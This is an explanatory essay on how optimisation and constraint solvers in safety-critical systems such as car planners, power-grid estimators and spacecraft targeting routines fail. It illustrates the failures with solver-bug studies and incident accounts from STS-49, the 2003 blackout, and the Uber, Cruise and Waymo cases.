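A solver-based component can create a hazard in four ways. It can return no usable answer, as when the car's planner runs out of time. It can return a wrong answer, such as two metres of clearance when an arithmetic error hides a smaller gap. It can correctly solve a problem that misdescribes the world, as when the planner ignores a cyclist because it has no constraint for one. Or it can return a correct answer that is unsafe to act on, as when the planner switches every tenth of a second between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. A more reliable solver would help only with the first two.

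### No usable answer

An iterative solver tends to take longest in dangerous situations. On an empty road, a car's best plan barely changes from one cycle to the next, so a solver that starts from the previous plan needs few rounds. When someone steps into the road, the previous plan is a poor starting point and the solver needs more rounds. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 metres per cycle, so it travels 7 metres during five cycles without a plan.

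Running times vary even more in integer programming. Most integer solvers use branch and bound. They first solve an easier version of the problem, without the rule that some variables must be whole numbers. If a yes-or-no variable comes out as 0.4, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with the variable at 0 and one with it at 1, and repeats. It stops exploring a branch that contains no solution, cannot beat the best solution so far, or yields a whole-number solution. In the worst case, each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of branches.

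In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) ran the open-source solver SCIP twice on each of 107 problems, the second time with the variables and constraints in a different order. Reordering does not change a problem mathematically, but SCIP finished one problem in the original order and hit the three-hour limit in the new order (the limit also covered the researchers' own checks). On another problem, the number of closed branches rose from 4,546 to 19,032. Whether a solver finishes within its time limit can therefore depend on the order in which a programmer listed the variables and constraints.

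*Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) uses this sensitivity to look for defects. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, has a solution. The researchers rewrite formulas using rules meant to simplify them, then run the solver five times on each version. If the solver is slower on the simplified version, they treat the slowdown as a possible defect.

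Some iterations never converge. Newton's method, which many equation solvers use, updates a guess $x$ by replacing it with $x - f(x)/f'(x)$. For $f(x) = x^3 - 2x + 2$, a guess of 0 leads to 1, and 1 leads back to 0, so the method repeats these two guesses forever, even though $f(x) = 0$ has a solution near −1.77. Failures to converge disrupted a Space Shuttle rendezvous in 1992 and grid monitoring before the 2003 North American blackout.

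An "infeasible" answer may be perfectly correct and still leave the car without a plan. When a pedestrian steps out too close, the car should still brake as hard as it can, but the two-metre constraint treats a gap of 1.9 metres and a collision as equally unacceptable. Designers therefore often soften such a constraint by allowing a shortfall $s \ge 0$ and charging for it:

$$\text{minimise } f(x) + \rho s \quad\text{subject to}\quad 2 - d(x) \le s.$$

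This constraint can no longer make the problem infeasible, but the planner may now give up clearance for a smoother ride. Suppose the car would pass the pedestrian at 1 metre without braking, and each m/s² of braking adds 0.25 metres, so keeping 2 metres requires 4 m/s². If the penalty is $b^2$ for braking at $b$ m/s² and $\rho$ for each metre of shortfall, the planner brakes harder only while the added braking penalty, $2b$, is below the reduction in the shortfall penalty, $0.25\rho$. It therefore brakes at $b = \rho/8$. With $\rho = 16$, it brakes at 2 m/s² and passes at 1.5 metres, although it could have kept 2. It keeps the full distance only if $\rho$ is at least 32.

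### Calling code that misreads the answer

A solver typically returns a status and a list of numbers, and the calling program can use the numbers whatever the status is. If the car's software rejects a plan only when the status is "infeasible", it will also carry out plans returned with the status "time limit" or "numerical failure". After a time limit, the list may hold an unfinished plan in which the planned braking would not produce the planned positions. After a numerical failure, it may hold the plan from the previous cycle, or zeros, and zero is a valid braking command. A safer program uses the numbers only if the status is on a list of accepted statuses, so it also rejects any new status that a later version of the solver introduces.

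The opposite mistake is to treat a "time limit" status as proof that no plan exists. The car might then brake hard on a motorway when the solver would have found a lane change with a few more milliseconds.

Similar confusion can affect a system before it enters service. A railway engineer might use an SMT solver to check whether any signal setting lets two trains onto the same track. "Satisfiable" means that such a setting exists, "unsatisfiable" means that none does, and "unknown" means that the solver could not determine which. A script that raises an alarm only on "satisfiable" will also pass the design when the result is "unknown". Testing the solver will not reveal any of these mistakes, because the fault is in the program that calls it.

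### Tolerances

Computers usually store fractional numbers to about 16 significant digits, so most calculations involve some rounding. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A solver that allowed no error would then find no $x$ that equals 0.1 + 0.2 and is at most 0.3, so solvers accept small violations of constraints. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, has a default tolerance of $10^{-6}$ for constraints and $10^{-5}$ for integrality (how far a variable may be from a whole number and still count as one), according to *Tolerances and User-Scaling* in its documentation.

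A tiny tolerance can permit a large error. Suppose an optimiser plans coolant flow in a chemical plant. The variable $y$ is 1 if a valve is open and 0 if it is closed, and $x$ is the flow through the valve in litres per second. A common way to link them is

$$x \le M y, \qquad M = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

If $y$ is exactly 0, the flow $x$ must be 0, and if $y$ is 1, the limit is too high to matter. But the solver accepts $y = 0.00001$ as zero, which lets $x$ reach $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 10$. The plan lists the valve as closed and also relies on 10 litres per second flowing through it. Once the operators close the valve, the reactor downstream gets 10 litres per second less than planned.

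Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this effect "trickle flow". The objective can make it more likely. If opening a valve adds 1,000 to the objective being minimised, setting $y$ to 0.00001 adds only 0.01, so the solution can include the flow with almost none of the penalty.

The problem occurs in practice. In *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), a Gurobi user asked about results that looked wrong in a model with more than 400,000 variables. The reply explained that $x$ could reach about 0.045 while its switch still counted as zero.

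The simplest repair is a smaller $M$. If the pipe can carry at most 50 litres per second, $M = 50$ limits the trickle to 0.0005. Gurobi's *Dealing with big-M constraints* also suggests indicator constraints, which state directly that $x$ must be 0 when $y$ is 0, though often with some loss of performance. Tightening the integrality tolerance helps less. At the smallest value Gurobi allows, $10^{-9}$, the trickle in the original example falls to 0.001, but Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* warns that very tight tolerances may significantly increase running time. *Integrality*, in the documentation for AIMMS, a modelling system that calls Gurobi, warns that too small a value may make the solver wrongly report that the problem is infeasible.

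The choice of units matters too. SCIP accepts a constraint $a^Tx \le b$ if

$$\frac{a^Tx - b}{\max\{1, |b|, |a^Tx|\}} < \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is $10^{-6}$ by default. Suppose a constraint limits a drug dose to 5 micrograms but the programmer writes it in grams, as $0.000005$. The denominator is then 1, and the solver accepts any dose just under 6 micrograms, almost 20 percent too much. Written in micrograms, the same constraint permits an excess of only about 0.000005 micrograms.

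A solver can reject a solution that it produced itself. In *The output of Gurobi's solution isn't qualified as its own input*, a user reports that Gurobi did not accept its own solution as feasible when it was fed back in. A program that rechecks a stored plan with the solver could therefore reject a plan that the solver approved earlier.

### Rounding errors in the search

Rounding can also make a solver discard a branch that contains the solution. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, showed this with a harmless-looking problem whose coefficients and solution were all small integers. Several leading solvers of the time failed to find the solution or claimed that there was none. Neumaier and Shcherbina also gave a correction that takes little computation and prevents a solver from wrongly discarding a branch, provided every variable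 has reasonably tight upper and lower limits.

To measure how often such errors occur, Hoen and Gleixner used exact arithmetic to recheck SCIP's decisions to close branches. They found no wrong decision in 55 of 57 easy problems, although SCIP ran out of time on six of the 55. In a set of 50 problems that earlier researchers had chosen as numerically difficult, they found none in 25 problems with the original order and none in 27 with the other.

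Even in the difficult set, only about one closed branch in 18,000 was wrong. But a single mistake can be enough to spoil the answer:

| Problem | SCIP's answer | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIM-200 | Infeasible | Optimum of 200 |
| ALU10_1 | Optimum of 86, or infeasible after reordering | Infeasible |
| BERND2 | Optimum of about 11,209 | Optimum of about 113,091 |

On AIM-200, SCIP closed 7,414 branches, one of them wrongly. An error like this could make the car's planner report that no safe plan exists when one does. The opposite error, which occurred on ALU10_1, could make the solver accept a plan that violates the car's constraints.

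The researchers also tightened SCIP's constraint tolerance from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$. This removed many of the false solutions, but SCIP then had to explore more branches, which takes longer and creates more opportunities for error. They had switched off most of SCIP's usual techniques to keep the analysis manageable, so the error rates may differ in normal use. Their results support the common view that these solvers are reliable on well-behaved problems. Designers of a safety-critical system can rely on this only if they can show that the numbers the solver receives in service will also be well behaved.

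### Bugs in solver software

Solvers are large programs and contain ordinary programming errors. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) reports that the solver SCIP grew from about 704,000 to 1,018,000 lines of code in ten years. SCIP's releases from 8.0.1 to 8.1.1 list 51 fixes to its integer-programming code.

One bug in the solver SCIP had stayed open for more than three years after a user reported it. SCIP gave the right answer with its default settings but a wrong one with more aggressive simplification. The cause was a routine that miscalculated the largest value part of a constraint could take. In a small example, it returned 153,600 instead of 313,600, and later steps relied on the wrong value. The researchers traced such faults with a program that repeatedly removes parts of a failing problem and checks whether the failure remains. In one case, it reduced a problem from 3,117 variables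 to 7.

Other researchers look for bugs by generating large numbers of test problems. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) introduced STORM, an early tool of this kind. STORM assigns values to the variables in an existing formula, works out which parts of the formula are true under those values, and combines the parts into new formulas that are also true. Each new formula therefore has a known solution, so a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" must be wrong. STORM found 29 such bugs in three of the seven mature solvers tested, and developers had fixed 19 of them by the time of the paper.

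Mansur and colleagues call these bugs critical because a false "unsatisfiable" is hard to catch. When a solver answers "satisfiable", it normally supplies values that another program can substitute into the formula to check the answer. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no such values, so checking it requires a proof, which not every solver produces. In the railway example, a false "unsatisfiable" would mean that a signalling design that lets two trains collide passes the check.

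Simple formulas can trigger these bugs. One of the simplification procedures in Z3, a widely used SMT solver, answered "unsatisfiable" to a formula equivalent to

$$\neg B \,\wedge\, \neg(\neg A \wedge B) \,\wedge\, A,$$

although setting $A$ true and $B$ false satisfies it. The middle part is redundant, and without it the bug disappeared. Testing a few typical formulas would probably not have exposed this.

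More recent tools still find bugs. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used a language model to write programs that generate formula fragments, then inserted the fragments into existing formulas and compared the answers of Z3 and cvc5, another leading solver. About ten million tests produced 727 failures, which the researchers reduced to 45 bug reports. Developers confirmed 43 of these and fixed 40.

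The 45 reports consist of 35 crashes, 6 invalid models (the solver correctly answers "satisfiable" but supplies values that do not work) and 4 soundness bugs (the solver answers "satisfiable" when the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", or the reverse). Two of the reports were duplicates for Z3, which leaves 43 confirmed bugs, although the paper's text counts all 35 crashes among those 43. Between eight and ten of the confirmed bugs gave wrong answers, depending on which type the duplicates were.

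Most of the bugs were only in development versions, so using the newest development code in a critical system would be unwise. An older release is not necessarily safer, though, because some bugs did reach official releases, and three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. The fuzzing tools also left much of each solver untested, mostly executing less than half of its code in 24-hour runs with default settings.

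In October 2026, *Typed Template Fuzzing* reported that a six-month campaign had found 128 previously unknown bugs, and that developers had confirmed 107 of them. The total includes bugs in compilers and other programs as well as in the solvers Z3 and cvc5, so it does not measure how common solver bugs are.

Errors can also arise before the solver starts. Engineers often write constraints in a modelling language, and other software translates them into a form the solver accepts. In *Mutational Fuzz Testing for Constraint Modeling Systems*, Vanroose, Bleukx and colleagues (2024) tested one such translator, CPMpy, together with the solvers behind it. They changed problems in ways that should preserve every solution and checked whether the solutions remained. They found 52 bugs in about a year and a half, including 29 crashes, 3 performance problems and 13 wrong answers. Five of the 13 wrong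 answers came from the systems behind CPMpy (two from OR-Tools and three from MiniZinc), which leaves eight in CPMpy itself that replacing the solver would not have fixed.

A wrong answer is harder to notice than a crash because, as Vanroose and colleagues stress, it comes without an error message. None of these studies shows how often a deployed system gets a wrong answer, because the researchers chose unusual inputs to provoke failures. They also tested large general-purpose solvers, not the small custom solvers that run inside vehicles. A custom solver has less code that could contain bugs, but it also has fewer users who might report them.

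### Correct answers to the wrong model

A flawless solver still solves only the problem it receives. Suppose a city needs 100 MW of electricity. A distant power station charges 20 dollars per MWh, a local one charges 50, and the line from the distant station can carry 60 MW. If $a$ is the distant station's output and $b$ the local one's, the operator's problem is

$$\text{minimise } 20a + 50b \quad\text{subject to}\quad a + b = 100,\quad a \le 60,\quad a, b \ge 0.$$

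The solution is to buy 60 MW from the distant station and 40 MW locally. If somebody forgets the constraint $a \le 60$, the solution becomes to buy all 100 MW from the distant station, which overloads the line by two thirds. Optimisation makes the omission worse because the solver will exceed the limit whenever doing so saves money. A dispatcher who habitually split the demand equally would never have exceeded it.

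Stale data can have the same effect even when no constraint is missing. On a hot afternoon the line may safely carry only 50 MW, and a solver still using the morning limit of 60 MW will overload it by 20 percent. When the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a 300-millisecond-old measurement of a pedestrian's position relative to it is wrong by about 4 metres.

A poorly chosen objective can cause harm, as a poorly chosen reward can in reinforcement learning. If a planner's objective penalises harsh braking but not late braking, the planner may delay braking for as long as the constraints allow. Reviewing the objective and constraints before use will not reveal every gap, because many of the inputs arrive only in operation. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner has no constraint for that person, and a plan that runs them over can be optimal. A certificate of optimality would still be valid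 for that plan, because it covers only the problem as written.

### The optimiser's curse

Errors in a model can mislead an optimiser even when they are zero on average. Suppose option $i$ has true value $\mu_i$ and the model's estimate is $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The optimiser chooses the option $i^*$ with the highest estimate. An option can come out on top because it is good or because its error is favourable, so the winner's estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it applies to decisions based on imperfect estimates generally. The argument fits on one line:

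$$\mathbb{E}[V_{i^*}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i V_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is at least as high as any particular one, so its average is at least as high as every $\mu_i$. The second holds because no choice can be better than the best option. Neither inequality requires the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

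The size of the effect does depend on such details. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$, the best-looking of 3 options is overestimated by $0.85s$ on average, the best-looking of 10 by about $1.5s$, and the best-looking of 100 by about $2.5s$. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about $2s$ for 30.

The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than the 2006 paper stated. In a correction the following year, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave these figures for three options:

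| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.85s$ | 33% |
| $1s$ | $0.54s$ | 73% |
| $2s$ | $0.21s$ | 92% |

The original paper had put the overestimates in the last two rows at 0.22 and 0.05.

The same reasoning applies when an optimiser uses a learned model. Suppose the planner compares 100 plans using a network that predicts how much clearance each would leave, with a standard error of 0.2 metres. If every plan would really leave 2.0 metres and the planner picks the one with the largest predicted clearance, the prediction for that plan will be about 2.5 metres.

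Using the network as a constraint can be worse. Suppose the planner accepts only plans with a predicted clearance of at least 2 metres, but all 100 would really leave 1.6. A plan passes if the network overestimates it by 0.4 metres, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe plan passes is

$$1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 0.90.$$

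A network that correctly rejects 97.7 percent of these plans would accept at least one in nine out of ten scenes. The planner would then choose it because no other plan satisfies the constraint.

In practice, a network's errors on similar plans are correlated, so 100 plans give fewer than 100 independent chances of a mistake. But a continuous optimiser can search beyond any fixed set of 100 plans by following the slope of the network's prediction towards whichever plan looks best, much as an attacker calculates an adversarial input. It may also reach plans unlike any in the training data, where the errors may not average to zero. For both reasons, a network's average error on ordinary test data is a poor guide to its error on the plan the optimiser selects.

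The standard correction is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and everything is normal, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(V_i - m).$$

When $\tau = s$, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the mean. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, their order stays the same and the optimiser picks the same option. The corrected value is still more realistic, which helps when the system compares it with a safety limit. If uncertainty varies, the correction lowers the less certain high estimates more, which can change the choice. The correction relies on $m$, $\tau$ and $s$ being about right, which they may not be for a learned model in unfamiliar conditions.

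### Correct answers that are unsafe to act on

An optimal plan often lies exactly at the limit of a constraint. If a planner must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians and is penalised for leaving the centre of the lane, it will steer around a pedestrian at exactly 2 metres. If the car's distance estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the real distance will be under 2 metres about half the time. Planning for 2.33 metres reduces this to 5 percent, and planning for 2.62 metres reduces it to 0.1 percent. However, a larger margin leaves more street scenes without any feasible plan.

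A solver can also return a plan that is only the best among similar plans, when a very different plan would be safer. For example, the requirement to keep two metres from a pedestrian is not convex, because a car may pass on the left or on the right, but the average of those two plans drives straight at the person. A solver that improves its plan in small steps will usually stay on the side where it started. It might return a plan that brakes hard and squeezes past on the right when the left side is empty, and it may still report that plan as "optimal".

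A series of plans can also lead to a collision even if each plan is safe on its own. For example, a box may lie in the middle of the lane, with a cost of 10.0 for passing on the left and 10.1 for passing on the right. Sensor noise changes these costs by a few tenths, so the side with the lower cost may change from one cycle to the next. Because the car carries out only the first step of each plan, it steers a little left, then a little right, and continues almost straight towards the box, although every plan would have avoided it. Designers can discourage this by adding a cost for changing sides. If that cost is 0.5, the planner switches only when the other side is better by more than 0.5. But it will also be slower to switch when there is a good reason, for example if a cyclist appears on the chosen side.

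### Different answers to the same problem

A solver can also give different answers for identical inputs. Hoen and colleagues point out that the result of adding several numbers on a computer can depend on the order of the additions. With standard 64-bit numbers, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. When a solver divides its work among several processor cores, the cores may finish in a different order each time, so the program may add their results in a different order. The cores may also share newly found solutions at different times. Either difference can change which branch the solver explores next, and the rest of the search may then differ greatly between runs.

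A time limit set in seconds can also change the plan a solver returns, because a computer that is busy with other tasks completes fewer rounds before time runs out.

Two answers to the same problem can differ and still both count as optimal. Hoen and Gleixner note that commercial solvers by default stop once they have proved that their solution is within 0.0001 to 0.01 percent of the best possible. For a power schedule costing 10 million dollars, 0.01 percent is 1,000 dollars, and two schedules that close in cost may start different power stations.

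Some solvers have a deterministic parallel mode, which makes the cores exchange information at fixed points in the calculation instead of whenever they are ready. This mode is usually somewhat slower. It guarantees the same answer only for the same problem in the same form, and typically only with the same software version and settings.

A learned model that replaces the solver can also be sensitive to how a problem is written. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) examined models that imitate optimisers for power grids and other networks. Some gave inconsistent answers when the researchers described the same network differently, for example by reordering the rows of a table or listing a connection in the opposite direction. Models with random parameters also failed, so training cannot be the only cause.

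When a solver can give different answers to the same inputs, faults are harder to investigate, because engineers who replay the recorded inputs may not see the plan that the car followed. This variation also interferes with a common safety technique, in which two computers perform the same calculation and the system shuts down if their results differ. Two working planners could plan routes around opposite sides of the same box, and the system would shut down even though neither had a fault. Designers can force both computers to follow identical steps, but then any bug in the solver affects both. Or they can let the answers differ and separately check whether each plan satisfies the constraints.

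## What has happened when such components failed in service?

### The Space Shuttle's targeting routine

In May 1992, the Space Shuttle *Endeavour*'s computers failed to calculate the next engine burn as the shuttle approached INTELSAT VI, a communications satellite stranded in too low an orbit. *Lessons Learned From Seven Space Shuttle Missions* (Goodman, 2007) gives one of the few detailed public accounts of a solver failing in service.

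The routine that failed solves Lambert's problem, which asks what velocity will carry a spacecraft from one point to another in a given time. Let $r(\Delta t;\,r_1,v)$ be the position a spacecraft reaches after time $\Delta t$ if it leaves $r_1$ at velocity $v$. The routine looks for the $v$ that satisfies

$$r(\Delta t;\,r_1,v) = r_2,$$

where $r_2$ is the point the shuttle should reach. The burn then supplies the difference between $v$ and the current velocity. No simple formula gives $v$, so the routine has to find it by iteration.

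The routine had converged 35 times on this mission, STS-49. On the seventh day it failed twice while computing the burn that would put the shuttle on an intercept course. The crew reloaded the software in case it had become corrupted, but the routine failed again. The reload also erased some of the statistical information the navigation software had built up from star and radar sightings.

Three astronauts were already in the airlock, and the shuttle did not have enough propellant to both delay the approach and make another attempt later in the mission. Mission Control stopped relying on the onboard routine. It computed a delaying burn, which gave it one more orbit (about 90 minutes) to collect radar data, then computed the remaining burns on the ground and read them to the crew. The crew had practised this procedure in simulations for years, but nobody had used it in flight. The procedure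 worked, and the astronauts captured the satellite by hand.

During the extra orbit, the onboard routine succeeded twice and failed once more. It had now failed in four of six attempts, after 35 successes in a row. If every run had an independent one-in-36 chance of failing, four failures in six runs would occur about once in 100,000 sets of six. All six attempts were for the same burn, and similar numbers kept triggering the same fault, so rerunning the routine was a poor remedy.

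The fault was in a call to a library function that returns the middle of three numbers. One of the three had about 16 significant digits (double precision), and the other two had only about 7 (single precision). Engineers had discovered in 1989 that the function treated all its inputs as single precision, although it was meant for double. They analysed every use of the function in the flight software and corrected the function. STS-49 was the first mission to fly a rendezvous after that correction. The correction was right in itself, but it made the mismatch in precision matter. When a loop mixes precisions, rounding differences can prevent it from ever meeting its stopping test. Tests on shuttle flight computers at several sites and simulations with the crew had not revealed the problem.

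The repair led to a second fault. Engineers fixed the mismatch and also added code meant to help the routine converge. On the evening of 8 September 1993, four days before the planned launch of another mission, STS-51, the routine failed in a simulation, this time in a different part of the program. By 11 September, investigators had traced the failure to a rare numerical condition in the new convergence code. They briefed the crew on a workaround the same day, and the real rendezvous went smoothly.

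Goodman counts 45 missions between April 1993 and August 2005 that used the routine without a failure in flight. That is a good record, but a routine that failed on one mission in 16 would still complete 45 in a row without failing about 5 percent of the time.

Neither incident threatened the safety of the flight, according to Goodman. Mission Control could compute the burns separately and had an hour and a half to do it. When a car's planner fails to converge, the car has only about a tenth of a second to find an alternative.

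### The state estimator and the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. A solver that should have helped give warning had been out of service for most of the afternoon, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The solver was a state estimator at MISO, the organisation that watched over the reliability of much of the Midwest's grid. Meters cover only part of a network, and their readings disagree slightly. An estimator therefore looks for the voltages $x$ that best fit all the readings $z_i$ together, typically by solving

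$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $h_i(x)$ is what meter $i$ ought to show if the voltages were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's usual error. The functions $h_i$ depend on which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines carry 100 MW between the same two substations and one of them trips. The meters now show 0 and 100 MW. If the model still has both lines in service, the flows on them must be equal, so the best fit is 50 MW on each, which disagrees with both meters by 50 MW. In a large network, an error like this can also stop the iteration from converging.

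MISO normally ran its estimator every five minutes and fed the results into a contingency analysis, which checks whether the grid could withstand the loss of one more line or power station. MISO considered both tools still under development.

At about 12:15, the estimator's solution differed from the readings by more than the permitted amount. A line belonging to the utility Cinergy was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would send its status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

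Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed to solve. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. The line was outside MISO's area, and MISO's model still showed it in service. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, and an operator replied, mistakenly, that it was working. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to solve a model that could not match the readings. Then the operator phoned PJM, the neighbouring grid organisation, and learned that the line was out. The contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41. Both tools were back in automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

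Nothing in this account points to a defect in the estimator's method. Twice it had the wrong list of working lines, and for about an hour and a half in between it wasn't running on schedule. The idle period was arguably the more worrying failure, because a solver that has stopped running leaves its last good answer in place, with no large mismatch to alert an analyst that something is wrong.

The estimator was only one contributor to the blackout. The trouble began in the utility FirstEnergy's network in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's alarm software, which was not a solver, failed shortly after 14:14, and nobody in its control room realised for more than an hour. FirstEnergy also ran no contingency analysis after a 597 MW generating unit shut down at 13:31, or after a major line tripped at 15:05. When investigators simulated the network without the line but with the unit still running, the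 overloads above emergency limits disappeared.

MISO might have warned FirstEnergy earlier if the estimator had been working. But FirstEnergy's operators would still have had to believe the warning and act on it, and that afternoon they discounted what other organisations told them because their own screens showed outdated data that looked normal. The Task Force lists inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators as one of several causes, along with FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system and its operators' lack of awareness of what was happening.

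### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system, travelling at about 72 km/h, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the system had interpreted her:

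| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
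| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time and the system tracked her until the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. She was pushing a bicycle, so "bicycle" was an understandable label. The labels did so much harm because the system was designed to ignore an object's earlier positions when predicting its path whenever its classification changed. Each time her label changed, the system assumed she was standing still or moving along a lane, even though she had been walking steadily across the road.

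The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as she did. The system could have predicted her crossing from her observed speed, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Either a steadier classifier or a better rule about past positions might therefore have been enough. Uber changed the rule after the crash.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop. At full speed it covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so the system could have waited about 3.5 seconds after first detecting the pedestrian and still braked in time to avoid her.

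The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so the system suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h. Had it braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the emergency, the impact would have been at roughly 30 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to build up.

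The Volvo had its own automatic braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit could have been smaller.

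The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars, for rarely checking what operators did, and for not guarding against people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

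The classifier's unstable output was part of the chain of events that led to the death in Tempe. The investigators recorded what the classifier output but not why, and their findings concern how Uber managed a limitation that it should have expected. Tempe is often cited as a death caused by machine learning because object classifiers in automated cars are usually learned, but this evidence is not enough to show that.

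### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on for about six metres, dragging her underneath. Cruise (2024) later released an inquiry report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

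Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the first impact, so perception was not the main failure. The car predicted a path for each and checked both against its own, but it did not account for a possible collision between the two. The woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The car started to brake 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but it counted the car's failure to predict that she would enter its lane as a contributing factor.

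The car's estimate of her position was inaccurate, so its collision detection software concluded that something had hit the side of the car. The car was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location and the car moved off. It reached 12 km/h and stopped only because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other wheels, which the software treated as a fault.

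The Cruise car briefly detected the woman's legs while she was under it, but did not classify or track them. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

It is unclear how much of this came from learned components. The software classified the pedestrian only intermittently, but Exponent ruled out that this contributed to the dragging, because the car responds to a collision with any non-vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The inaccurate position estimate could have come from a learned detector or from the conventional tracking software around it, and outsiders cannot tell which because of the redactions. The map label was an error in stored data. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise's recall concerned the collision detection subsystem, which made the car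 pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the inquiry contains almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other. Koopman (2024), a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, wrote an independent analysis, but he drew mostly on the same two documents, so his paper is more an outside judgement of the evidence than a second source of it.

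### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. The car had stopped beside the bus, then passed its extended stop arm while children were getting off. Every US state requires drivers to stop then. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's first explanation, which was that the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible.

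Waymo's recall filing that December described a different mechanism. According to the extract in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the way and drive on "in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". Waymo added that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional.

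If that account is right, the car detected the bus but still acted wrongly, because a goal that makes sense around city buses outweighed a legal duty around school buses. Waymo has not said whether a learned model, a written rule or an optimiser made the decision. Any of the three could produce this behaviour, and each would need a different fix.

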